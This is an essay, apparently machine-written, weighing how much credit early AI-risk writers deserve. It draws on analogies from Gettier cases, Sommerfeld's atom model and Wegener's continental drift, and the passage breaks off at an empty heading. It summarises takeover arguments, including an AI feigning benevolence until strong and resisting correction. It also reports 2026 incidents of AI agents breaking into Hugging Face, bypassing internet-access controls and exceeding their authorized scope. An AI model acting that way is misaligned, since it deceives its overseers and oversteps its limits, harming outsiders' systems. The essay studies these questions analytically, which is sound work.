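# Crediting early AI-risk thinkers for a right priority reached through mistaken mechanisms

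## What the early thinkers claimed, and what happened

From the 1960s to the mid-2010s, a few mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) belonged among humanity's leading concerns. I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom are the best known of them. They expected the danger to come from a machine able to do AI research, which would improve itself, far surpass human ability in a short time, and pursue a fixed goal whatever that meant for people. By 2026 AI had become a leading concern of governments and of the companies that build it, but through a different process, in which companies raced to train large neural networks (programs with billions of internal numbers that training adjusts using huge quantities of data) on vast computing budgets.

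People disagree about how much credit the early writers deserve. Their *conclusion* was that advanced AI should be a leading concern for humanity's future. Their *model* was the set of linked claims that led them to that conclusion, and a *mechanism* is one causal step in the model, such as an AI improving itself. A writer can be right about the conclusion and wrong about a mechanism, and for some mechanisms nobody can tell whether the writer was wrong or the step just hasn't happened yet.

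### The argument as a chain

Reduced to its links, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build a machine as intelligent as a human being.
2. Such a machine can do AI research, so it makes a better machine, which makes a better one again.
3. The process outruns everybody else, and one system ends up far ahead.
4. That system pursues whatever goal it happens to have, and it gathers resources and protects itself because these help with almost any goal.
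5. People can no longer correct it or switch it off.
6. So AI comes first among humanity's concerns, long before any such machine exists.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) set out nearly all of this in a few pages in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They thought the danger would come from an AI's indifference, not from a robot rebellion like those in films. A superintelligent AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. An unsafe AI might also pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop. They wrote that human-level AI might not arrive for decades, but that they could not rule out a surprise. Because the stakes were so high, they thought it best to plan for an earlier arrival.

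Different people supplied the links over half a century. Good, who had been a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, supplied self-improvement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Gizmodo notes that writers on AI rarely omit this passage. The paper's opening sentence is harder to fit into a history of warnings: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good wanted people to build the machine soon, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. According to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he also thought it more probable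 than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, centred the explosion on a single machine. In his default case, one "seed" AI, a program designed for self-improvement, becomes superintelligent in an "ultrarapid takeoff" and then holds, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power. Some of this was deliberate pessimism. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to assume a takeoff of weeks or hours, just as the engineer of a toll bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic. But he also thought the fast case was the most likely one, and that forecast, unlike the planning rule, can turn out false.

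The same work includes a calculation that bears on the last link. An AI that runs traffic control is responsible for the lives of a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI with advanced nanotechnology could affect a few billion people. On a strict count, a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI should therefore weigh as much as the certainty of the traffic controller. Yudkowsky did not hold himself to the strict count, but he still concluded that people should consider stakes as well as odds when deciding which scenario to prepare for. This reason for putting AI first depends only on a small chance of something very powerful, whether or not it comes from a seed AI or an intelligence explosion.

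Five years later Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), described another way AI could lead to disaster. Researchers accumulate working algorithms until the combined system is intelligent, never understand in any depth how it works, and believe without good reason that it will be friendly. This is much closer than the seed AI to how companies now train neural networks. Yet in the same chapter Yudkowsky compared early researchers' hopes for layered neural networks to alchemy.

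Omohundro (2007), a computer scientist, explained in *The Basic AI Drives* why such a machine would be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, keep their goals from being modified, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. He also expected self-improving systems to express their goals as a utility function, which ranks outcomes on a single scale of value.

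*Existential Risks* (2002), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, listed machine intelligence alongside nanotechnology and nuclear war as something that might determine whether humanity has a future. In 2012 Bostrom refined Omohundro's drives into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. He also claimed that almost any goal can accompany any level of intelligence. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined both ideas with Good's intelligence explosion and the possibility that one project could gain a large enough lead to dominate the world. The version of the argument that philosophers now debate is mostly his. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the arguments for catastrophe, bases its account of the explosion on Bostrom's book and a 2010 article by the philosopher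 David Chalmers.

Crediting only four thinkers oversimplifies the history. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline on the discussion forum LessWrong, lukeprog (2012) found older sources for most steps in the argument. Samuel Butler warned in 1863 that machines would supplant humanity and urged people to destroy them. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. Good wrote about the intelligence explosion in 1959, with human extinction as one possible outcome. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the matter, hoping that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. Cade, a writer now rarely cited, predicted in 1966 that building such a machine would take a major national effort and that rivalry between nations would guarantee the attempt. His prediction resembles the situation in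 2026 more than the idea of a lone seed AI does. lukeprog told a reader that the timeline could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often others reach these ideas independently. If several people reached the conclusion by different routes, it depended less on any one mechanism, and none of them can claim full credit.

### AI risk becomes a central concern

For most of this period few people listened. In January 2006, Yudkowsky looked for major works on the global risks of AI and found none to cite. The charity evaluator GiveWell wrote in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* that its staff first thought the subject worth a look because the stakes seemed high and it seemed to get little attention.

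Nobody could give that second reason in 2026. On September 23, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, briefed the United Nations Security Council. The Associated Press headlined its report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* Six days later, President Trump and the chiefs of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on "super intelligence", which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press headlined that report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

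The companies had also begun to pause their own work. In July OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped again after an agent in training bypassed the controls on its internet access.

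All this shows that AI has become a central concern, but not that it is dangerous, because attention follows money, fashion and advocacy as well as danger. Some of the attention also came from the early writers' own campaigning, so it can't independently confirm their claims. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that talk of extinction benefits the largest companies by letting them pose as the only credible guardians of safety and by distracting regulators from surveillance and concentrated power. An executive who warns the Security Council about his product is also telling it that the product is powerful. The pauses are better evidence than the speeches because the companies lost training time and were responding to particular incidents. But the pauses only show that systems misbehaved in testing and training, which is far from the end of the chain.

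### Three conclusions of different strength

How right the early writers were depends heavily on which conclusion one attributes to them. The mildest is that AI would soon matter enormously. A stronger one is that people would find it hard to control AI. The strongest is that AI would probably kill everyone.

The claim that AI would matter enormously has the best support. El Louadi rejects every link in the chain of argument from Good to Bostrom, yet he counts more than 300 million jobs at risk and four firms in control of 90% of the computing power. He agrees with the early writers that the stakes are very large, but he reaches that conclusion through economics, without any self-improving machine, so it owes little to them. The claim that AI would matter soon has fared less well. Good's date passed, and the 2010 paper wisely gave none.

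The claim that people would struggle to direct AI has some support. Bales and colleagues describe two toy cases. A system rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game learned to steer in circles collecting points and never won the race. Another learned to gather shields as protection from monsters and kept gathering them where there were no monsters. Writing in November 2025, El Louadi grants that alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend) is difficult, but he maintains that standard techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year. Since then, failures have affected outsiders' property, as at Hugging Face, and Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, covered the shelving of a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. However, people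 noticed, intervened and stopped the training. The record so far supports the claim that directing AI is hard, but not that it is impossible.

Nobody has tested the claim that AI would probably kill everyone. No system yet has the lead over humanity that the argument requires, so neither the calm of earlier years nor the incidents of 2026 can settle what would happen if one did. Bales and colleagues found little consensus. A small and vocal group treats extinction as the default outcome. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, and others doubt that it is anywhere near that high. El Louadi takes sixty years without an intelligence explosion as a reason to doubt that one is near. That is a fair point about timing, but it is very little evidence of what a machine would do once it had passed human researchers, because for nearly all of those years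 no machine came close.

Not all the early writers held this strongest view. Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. The 2010 paper said that AI could cause extinction, but also that predicting whether things would go well or badly was not its authors' job. Crediting or blaming these writers for confidently predicting doom attributes the claims of later books to them.

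### Four questions for each mechanism

Judging an early thinker's conclusion does not settle whether the proposed mechanisms were right. Each mechanism needs its own assessment of what the writer claimed, what reasons the writer gave, what happened, and whether the conclusion depended on the claim.

A small example comes from the 2010 paper, in which Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would require new insight and would not be solved by Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips. Their reason was that most people in the field saw software as the bottleneck. Largely the opposite happened. El Louadi cites studies in which performance rose smoothly with computing power and data across more than six orders of magnitude. The mistake was partly one of emphasis, because the 2010 paper also listed faster hardware, enormous datasets and growing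 industry spending among the reasons AI might succeed where it had failed before.

They used the software claim to argue that an intelligence explosion could be sudden. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. Without that spare hardware, the case for suddenness weakens. The case for starting work early is unaffected, because it rested on high stakes and an unknown date.

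## How a conclusion can be right when its reasons are wrong

The case for starting work early survived a wrong guess about software because it never depended on that guess. But a conclusion can also be true when the argument for it depends on a false premise. For example, someone might argue that whales live in water because whales are fish and fish live in water. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but whales are not fish. A valid argument with true premises must have a true conclusion, but the reverse does not hold, so confirming that whales live in water does not show that they are fish.

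A true conclusion still deserves some credit, because bad premises lead to false conclusions more often than good premises do. The amount depends on how easily someone could have reached the conclusion another way.

### Being right by luck

Many philosophers had defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) gives the two standard cases of people who meet that definition and yet don't know. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. Smith had good evidence for his belief, but it is true only because of the coins in his own pocket, which he hadn't counted.

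In the other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He has no idea where his friend Brown is, so he picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. This conclusion follows because an "either/or" statement needs only one true half. In fact, Jones is driving a rented car, and Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) agreed that such cases refute the old definition.

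Philosophers now discuss these cases as epistemic luck, and Duncan Pritchard's *Epistemic Luck* (2005) distinguishes two kinds. A detective who happens to overhear a confession is lucky to have the evidence, but she then knows who did it. Smith's luck is more damaging, because his belief was true even though his evidence pointed to Jones. Pritchard's test is whether the person could easily have formed a false belief in the same way, as Smith would have if he had carried nine coins.

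Like the Barcelona sentence, the early writers' conclusion can be true for more than one reason. "Advanced AI should be a leading concern" is true if a single machine improves itself overnight, but also if companies race to build ever larger neural networks, or if governments do. The writers mostly had the first possibility in mind, and the second one happened. But Smith chose Barcelona at random, whereas some early writers had thought about other routes to their conclusion. In 2006 Yudkowsky described researchers who build an intelligent system without understanding it, and in 1966 Cade predicted that rival nations would compete to build one. Writers who had considered several routes relied less on luck than Smith did. Still, a claim that would be true in so many different futures is easier to get right, so getting it right is a smaller achievement.

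### Sommerfeld's perfect formula

In physics, a wrong picture of the atom once gave an exact answer. Hydrogen gives off light only at particular wavelengths, and what look like single lines in its spectrum are clusters of lines very close together. In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld derived a formula for the energies behind this fine structure. He pictured the electron orbiting the nucleus in an ellipse, like a planet. Its mass changed with its speed, as relativity requires, which made the ellipse slowly turn. He allowed only orbits that satisfied a rule involving two whole numbers.

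In 1928, Paul Dirac's new quantum theory led to exactly the same fine-structure formula that Arnold Sommerfeld had derived in 1916 using elliptical orbits. Vickers (2019), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, explains that this is awkward because Dirac's theory has no such orbits, and physicists today attribute fine structure to the electron's spin, a built-in angular momentum that Sommerfeld's theory did not include. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics".

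Physicists have offered several explanations for why Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen agrees with Dirac's theory. The most popular is that Sommerfeld left out both the electron's wave behaviour and its spin, and in hydrogen the two errors happen to cancel. Granovskii (2004), in *Sommerfeld formula and Dirac's theory*, traced the agreement to a mistake of Sommerfeld's. Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that the agreement comes from an underlying symmetry the two theories share, not from luck.

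Vickers sides broadly with Biedenharn and starts from a simpler case, the energies of hydrogen without relativity. Here the energy is proportional to −1/n², where n is the sum of Sommerfeld's two whole numbers. The modern rule adds a half to each number, so Sommerfeld's version was wrong. But the two halves add up to one, so the sum is still a whole number and the list of allowed energies does not change. Since the mistake did not affect that list, it could not have been cancelling another mistake.

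Stefan Keppeler calculated that, with relativity included, the missing halves do make a difference and spin exactly offsets it, which seems to prove that Sommerfeld's success was a fluke. Vickers replies that Keppeler worked in an approximate theory from which spin can be removed, whereas it can't be removed from Dirac's full theory. He thinks the slow turning of Sommerfeld's ellipse plays the same role as spin in Dirac's theory, and that both come from making the theory obey relativity. This view requires accepting that a theory can be "right" in its abstract structure while its physical picture is wrong, and some philosophers don't accept that.

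Vickers argues that if many different starting assumptions lead to the same prediction, its success is weaker evidence for any one of them. This applies well beyond hydrogen, whoever is right about that case. The success of Sommerfeld's formula should raise belief in the mathematical structure a lot, because the formula follows directly from it, and belief in the orbits only a little. The early argument about AI is much looser than Sommerfeld's derivation, and its conclusion is far vaguer than a formula. Many assumptions would have led to that conclusion, so its success is little evidence for seed AI in particular.

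The hydrogen case also shows how a success can keep people from correcting a mistake. To compare the formula with measurements, physicists needed another rule about which jumps between energies an electron makes. Between 1916 and 1926 they tried six versions of the theory with different rules, and each one disagreed with the data somewhere. Most physicists ignored the disagreements or explained them away because the successes were so impressive. In January 1926 Niels Bohr wrote to a colleague that if the match had been less exact, they would not have been tempted to apply ordinary mechanics so crudely.

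### Which part of a theory deserves the credit

Sommerfeld's case belongs to a wider argument among philosophers of science. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least approximately true, and many argue that science's success would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with a list of once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off), caloric (heat as a fluid), and the aether (the supposed medium of light waves). He guessed that for every successful theory whose central objects exist, there were half a dozen successful ones whose central objects don't.

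Laudan's best example is the aether. Augustin Fresnel thought light was a wave in the aether, which does not exist. His theory implied that a bright spot would appear in the middle of the shadow of a round disc. Siméon Poisson derived this consequence as an objection to the theory, but François Arago found the spot when he tried the experiment. Laudan thinks this counts as a success if anything does.

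Laudan also gave cases of theories that were rejected even though their central claims were right. Chemists in the eighteenth century largely abandoned the atomic theory because it explained so little, and geologists long rejected Wegener's idea that continents drift. It would be equally mistaken to reject the early AI writers' conclusion because one of their mechanisms failed or to accept all of their mechanisms because the conclusion turned out to be right.

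Realists replied by dividing theories into parts. Philip Kitcher distinguished the parts that scientists used to reach a success from "idle wheels". Psillos (1996), in *Scientific Realism and the 'Pessimistic Induction'*, called this move *divide et impera*, divide and rule. On this view, the prediction of the bright spot came from Fresnel's wave equations and did not depend on the aether, so we should believe what he said about the waves but not what he said about the aether.

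Psillos later proposed a test, which Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, sets out and then criticizes. A hypothesis earns credit for a prediction if three things hold:

1. The hypothesis, together with the rest of the theory, leads to the prediction.
2. The rest of the theory alone does not lead to it.
3. No other available hypothesis, independently motivated and not made up for the purpose, could take its place.

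Psillos's test fairly clearly gives the credit to the general claim about power and control, and almost none to seed AI. The conclusion would no longer follow without the claim that people can build very powerful AI, but it would still follow without seed AI, because the stakes are high if any very powerful AI is possible and hard to control.

Lyons objects to Psillos's way of assigning credit. Whether another hypothesis could have replaced the one a scientist used has no bearing on what actually led the scientist to the prediction. If credit goes to whatever did lead there, it has to include weak analogies, mistaken calculations and even mystical beliefs. By this standard the mechanisms matter a great deal. Yudkowsky put AI first partly because he expected a single machine to become superintelligent within weeks or hours, and it would be odd to write the history as if he had reasoned only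 from stakes and odds. Both tests seem useful, Lyons's for working out what led a writer to a conclusion and Psillos's for deciding what a reader should still believe.

Laudan saw another problem with dividing theories into parts. If a successful test supports only some parts of a theory, then a very successful theory may still be false in its deepest claims, and the realist loses the reason for believing them. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, adds that philosophers identify the working parts partly by looking at what science now accepts. James Clerk Maxwell and other nineteenth-century physicists considered whether light could travel without a mechanical medium and concluded that it could not. They thought the aether was essential, and it came to look unnecessary only in hindsight.

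The same suspicion falls on anybody who says in 2026 that the takeoff was never an essential part of the argument about AI, since in 2001 it was the part Yudkowsky thought most likely. *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI* (2017), also by Vickers, claims that a proposition can contribute to a derivation and still not deserve belief. This gives the defenders some help, because they can admit that the takeoff helped early writers reach the conclusion without treating that as a reason to believe in it.

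### Bayes' rule and an invented example

Probability theory gives a way to say how far a success should raise belief in each part. Bayes' rule is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of a hypothesis H after an observation E equals its probability beforehand (the *prior*) times the probability of E if H is true (the *likelihood*), divided by the overall probability of E. That overall probability is the sum of prior times likelihood across all the hypotheses. The change in probability depends on the likelihoods, so an observation that is equally probable on two hypotheses cannot favour either over the other, however surprising it is.

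The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose that in the early 2000s someone considers three hypotheses: a self-improving machine takes off suddenly, as in the early model; AI comes to matter enormously but arrives gradually; or AI stays marginal. This person then learns that AI has become a central concern and that years of gradual, widely deployed progress came first.

| | Early model | AI matters, arrives gradually | AI stays marginal |
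|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Likelihood of "AI becomes a central concern" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Probability after learning this | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Likelihood of "years of gradual, widely deployed progress came first" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability after learning both | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

In the first step, the early model gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The other two hypotheses get 0.18 and 0.03, for a total of 0.39, so the early model's new probability is 0.18 / 0.39 = 0.46. The second step repeats the calculation with the new probabilities as priors.

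The public concern more than doubles the probability of both the early model and the gradual hypothesis, raising each by the same factor. The years of gradual progress are six times as probable on the gradual hypothesis as on the early model, a *likelihood ratio* of 6. The early model therefore ends at 0.13, below where it started, while the probability that AI matters, which is the sum of the first two columns, rises from 0.4 to 0.89. So the same evidence can strongly support a conclusion and count against the model that first led people to it.

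A defender of the early writers will object that 0.1 is too low. Yudkowsky and others described what would happen once a machine could do AI research as well as people can, and they said much less about the years before. A long period of ordinary products may always have been compatible with a sudden takeoff at the end. Raising the figure changes the result as follows.

| Likelihood of gradual progress on the early model | Early model, after both observations | "AI matters", after both observations |
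|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

At a likelihood of about 0.17, the early model's probability stays the same, and above that it rises. How probable the model is therefore depends almost entirely on a number that reasonable people dispute, but that number hardly affects the conclusion. Even a likelihood of zero would leave the probability of "AI matters" at 0.88.

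However, someone who raises the number because the early model made no claims about the years before takeoff must also accept that it gave no guidance about them. At 0.6 the model is exactly as probable as the gradual hypothesis, because neither observation now distinguishes them. The defender has avoided rejecting the model by giving up any claim that it predicted how AI would develop.

The conclusion is more sensitive to the 0.05, the chance that AI becomes a central concern even though it doesn't really matter, for instance because of a fashion or a sales campaign. Critics such as El Louadi, who think that companies gain from talk of extinction, would set it higher. Raising it to 0.2 lowers the final probability that AI matters from 0.89 to 0.68. The early writers' campaigning also raises this figure, since a warning can alarm people whether or not it is correct.

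### Excuses for a forecast that missed

Changing a likelihood after seeing the result is a temptation for anybody whose forecast has failed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over roughly two decades and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When events went against the experts, he asked them to look back, and he found the same defences again and again:

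- The conditions attached to the forecast did not hold.
- Something from outside, which nobody could have foreseen, upset a sound analysis.
- The predicted event almost happened.
- The forecast was wrong only on timing, and the event is still coming.
- The subject is too unpredictable for anybody to draw lessons from one miss.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
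- The forecast gave a probability, and improbable things sometimes happen.

Any of these can be true, but the experts used them selectively. Those whose forecasts came true rarely said that they had got the timing right by accident or that the opposite had almost happened. Tetlock had also asked some experts in advance how much a given outcome would change their minds. When the outcome went against them, they changed their minds less than they had said they would.

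The defence that early AI writers need most often is that they were wrong only on timing. Good forecast an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, so using this defence for him admits that the forecast was wrong. The defence is stronger for the takeoff, because no machine has yet clearly reached the point at which the takeoff is supposed to begin. But a prediction that can always be called late can never be shown wrong, and after enough years a forecaster who keeps using this defence should at least lower the odds they give the prediction.

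The defence that early AI-risk thinkers made the "right mistake" is stronger than it usually is, because Yudkowsky gave it in advance when he told designers to plan for a fast takeoff as a safety margin. A safety margin is not wrong just because it turns out to be unnecessary. But the defence does not cover his forecast that a fast takeoff was also the most likely case.

### Four kinds of credit

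People who argue about whether the early writers were right often have different kinds of credit in mind, and a writer can earn one kind without the others.

Credit for the prediction depends on how specific the claim was, how unlikely it seemed at the time, and how many others were making it. It doesn't depend on the reasons, so Smith would earn it for his claim about the ten coins, and Sommerfeld for his formula. Saying in 2001 that AI would be a leading concern of governments within a few decades was bolder than saying so in 2020, but less bold than giving a date or describing the kind of system that would cause the concern.

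Explaining why something happened takes more, because credit for the explanation belongs to whoever described the process that actually caused it. Kitcher's idle wheels and the disputed 0.1 matter for this kind of credit. Somebody who foresaw large networks, huge computing budgets and competing companies has a much better claim to it than somebody who foresaw a seed AI. A writer can also earn partial credit by being right about one link, such as the difficulty of giving a machine the goal its makers intend, and wrong about the next.

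Credit for acting on a conclusion should depend on what the person could have known at the time and whether the action made sense across the different ways things might have gone. Buying fire insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. Someone who began work on AI safety in the 2000s because even a small chance of disaster seemed worth insuring against may deserve credit whether or not the predicted takeoff happens. Someone who acted because they thought the takeoff was only a few years away deserves less, even if the work turned out to be useful. Sanitary reformers who cleaned up cities because they blamed cholera on bad air raise the same problem, since they did good for a mistaken reason. Acting on a prediction can also do harm that the prediction alone would not, so the effects of the action need to be judged separately.

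The last kind of credit is a reason for future deference, which means adopting someone's judgement because of who they are rather than the argument they give. It is the hardest to earn because it depends on whether the method behind the last success is likely to produce another. Immanuel Velikovsky correctly said that Venus is hot, but he based this on a story about planets colliding in historical times, and being right gave him no authority in astronomy.

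Stanford's "trust" argument against the realists applies especially well here. Suppose a realist defends an old theory by saying that its central term referred to something real, although scientists of the time were wrong about nearly everything else concerning it. That defense works, but it gives readers good reason not to trust the detailed descriptions in today's theories either. Similarly, an admirer can defend the early AI writers' record by reducing it to the claim that AI would become powerful and hard to direct. That record would then support trusting them on equally broad claims, but not on how quickly the next system will improve itself or what goals it will have.

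## Three precedents from science: continental drift, cholera and Venus

The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about what moves them. The sanitary reformers who blamed cholera on bad air and Immanuel Velikovsky, the psychiatrist who predicted a hot Venus, also reached correct conclusions through mistaken reasoning, but the three cases don't deserve equal credit. Wegener is now a hero of geology and most scientists regard Velikovsky as a crank, although both made claims that the experts of their day thought very unlikely.

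### Wegener's moving continents

In January 1911 Wegener wrote to his future wife that the east coast of South America seemed to fit into the west coast of Africa. The fit looked even better when he compared the edges of the continental shelves, the shallow sea floor around each continent, instead of the shorelines. He first lectured on the idea a year later and published a book about it in 1915. Other people had noticed the matching coasts before him, but according to the US Geological Survey's *Alfred Lothar Wegener*, he differed from them in searching other sciences for evidence that the two continents had once been joined.

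Wegener (1920) gathered evidence for continental drift in *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, the second edition of his book on the origin of continents and oceans. Folded rocks of the same age lie in South Africa and near Buenos Aires, and the grain of still older rocks lines up on both sides of the South Atlantic. Related earthworms live in Europe and North America, although earthworms can't cross an ocean. Ancient ice sheets left traces in the Congo and Togo, which are now hot, and swamp cypresses once grew on Spitsbergen, which is now frozen. These changes in climate make sense if the land has moved relative to the poles.

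Geologists already explained the shared animals and plants by supposing that land bridges, some as big as continents, had once crossed the oceans and later sunk. Wegener thought this was physically impossible. The Earth's crust floats on denser material, which is why Scandinavia is still rising by about a metre a century now that the weight of its ice sheet has gone, so a continent can't sink to the ocean floor. He also attacked the leading explanation of mountains, that the Earth cools, shrinks and wrinkles like a drying apple. He calculated that the most recent round of mountain folding alone would have required the Earth to cool by about 2,400 °C. Geologists who rejected drift because nobody could say what drove it weren't applying the same standard to the accepted theories, whose mechanisms also had problems.

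Wegener's account of the forces was much weaker than his evidence. He thought that continents drift towards the equator and towards the west, and he needed a cause for each movement. For the first he relied on *Polflucht*, or flight from the poles. Gravity acts on a floating continent at its centre of mass. Buoyancy acts at the centre of the material the continent displaces, which Wegener placed 2.4 km lower. Because the Earth bulges at the equator, "down" at the upper point is not quite parallel to "down" at the lower one. The two forces don't exactly cancel, and a small push towards the equator is left over. The physicist Paul Epstein later wrote it as

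F = (3/2) m d ω² sin 2φ

Here m is the mass of the continent, d is the distance between the two centres, ω is the Earth's rotation speed (as an angle per second), and φ is the latitude. The force is zero at the poles and the equator and greatest halfway between them. It is real but tiny. In the 1929 edition of his book, Wegener reported a calculation that put its maximum at 1/800,000 of the continent's weight.

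Wegener proposed two possible causes for the continents' westward movement and did not choose between them. One was that the Earth's rotation deflects continents as they move toward the equator, as it deflects the trade winds. The other was that the Sun and Moon raise tides in the solid Earth, and the resulting friction holds back its outer layers.

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist at Cambridge, thought continental drift was "impossible" because a small force can't push a continent across a sea floor that resists it. According to the Linda Hall Library, his 1924 book on the Earth gave the theory a single paragraph in an appendix. *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, by the British geologist Arthur Holmes, reports Jeffreys's calculation that the tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger to move continents as Wegener proposed, and that a force that strong would stop the Earth's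 rotation in about a year.

Many geologists rejected the evidence for continental drift as well as the forces proposed to explain it. Discover's *Continental Drift* quotes the president of the American Philosophical Society calling the theory "utter, damned rot". At a 1926 conference in New York, leading experts attacked every line of evidence. According to Discover, many of their criticisms were valid, especially those of the mechanism.

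Wegener had prepared for this objection. He ended his 1920 chapter on causes by calling his ideas about them first, groping attempts. He wrote that drift would stand even if these ideas proved essentially wrong, because people must accept a movement that observations show happened, whether or not they can explain it. Logically he was right. His evidence came from rocks, animals and old climates, and none of it assumed flight from the poles or tides, so the case for movement was almost as strong without those forces.

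The critics still had a point, because a claim deserves more doubt when nobody can think of a cause for it. But they were wrong to rule out every possible force because two had failed. Holmes avoided this mistake. He accepted Jeffreys's figure and concluded that the main forces must arise within the Earth. He then proposed that heat from radioactivity keeps the mantle, the thick layer beneath the crust, slowly churning. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, calls this a solution to the mechanism problem and notes that Wegener touched on such currents too. Geologists therefore had a promising mechanism by about 1930, but most of them rejected drift for another thirty years.

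### Greenland's imaginary speed

The evidence Wegener was proudest of turned out to be wrong. If continents still move, astronomers should be able to measure it, and he expected Greenland to be moving away from Europe fastest. Expeditions had determined the longitude of north-east Greenland in 1823, 1870 and 1907. Comparing the results gave a westward shift of 420 m in the first interval, or 9 m a year, and 1,190 m in the second, or 32 m a year. The European Geosciences Union gives the actual drift as at most 3 cm a year, so the larger figure was about a thousand times too high.

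Wegener considered measurement error. The average errors were about 124 m for each of the first two expeditions and 256 m for the last. Combining the errors for the second interval gives √(124² + 256²), or about 284 m, and the supposed shift is more than four times that. But his error figures were based on how closely the observations within each series agreed, so they would not have revealed an error that shifted a whole series in the same direction. All three expeditions had used observations of the Moon, a method that he admitted was imprecise.

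Later measurements should have made people suspicious. In 1932 a surveyor named Jelstrup measured Greenland's position again with wireless time signals and found a shift of 615 m since 1870, or ten metres a year. A 1934 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Wegener Theory*, treated his result as proof of drift. But Wegener's figures had Greenland moving 1,190 m between 1870 and 1907, so for both to be right, the island would have had to move west and then more than half a kilometre back. *The Supposed Westward Drift of Greenland* quotes Nørlund, director of the Danish Geodetic Survey, who reported in 1937 that measurements made in 1927 and 1936 from the same pillar on the west coast practically agreed. He thought Wegener had "overrated" the accuracy of primitive instruments. At three centimetres a year, Greenland would have moved only about 27 cm between the Danish measurements, far too little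 for them to detect.

Wegener believed these speeds partly because his dates were wrong. O'Hara (2018) notes in a history of geology that Wegener thought the North Atlantic was still nearly closed about two million years ago, which makes that ocean much too young. An ocean that widens by 1,000 km in half a million years must widen by two metres a year, but over 50 million years it needs only two centimetres a year. Since he expected fast movement, the bad measurements seemed to him to confirm it.

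He had a strong case but was a poor judge of which part of it was strong. In the first edition he called changes in longitude across the Atlantic his *experimentum crucis*, the decisive test. By 1920 nobody had confirmed any change between Europe and North America, so he relied on Greenland instead and wrote that its importance could hardly be rated too highly.

### What geologists accepted in the 1960s

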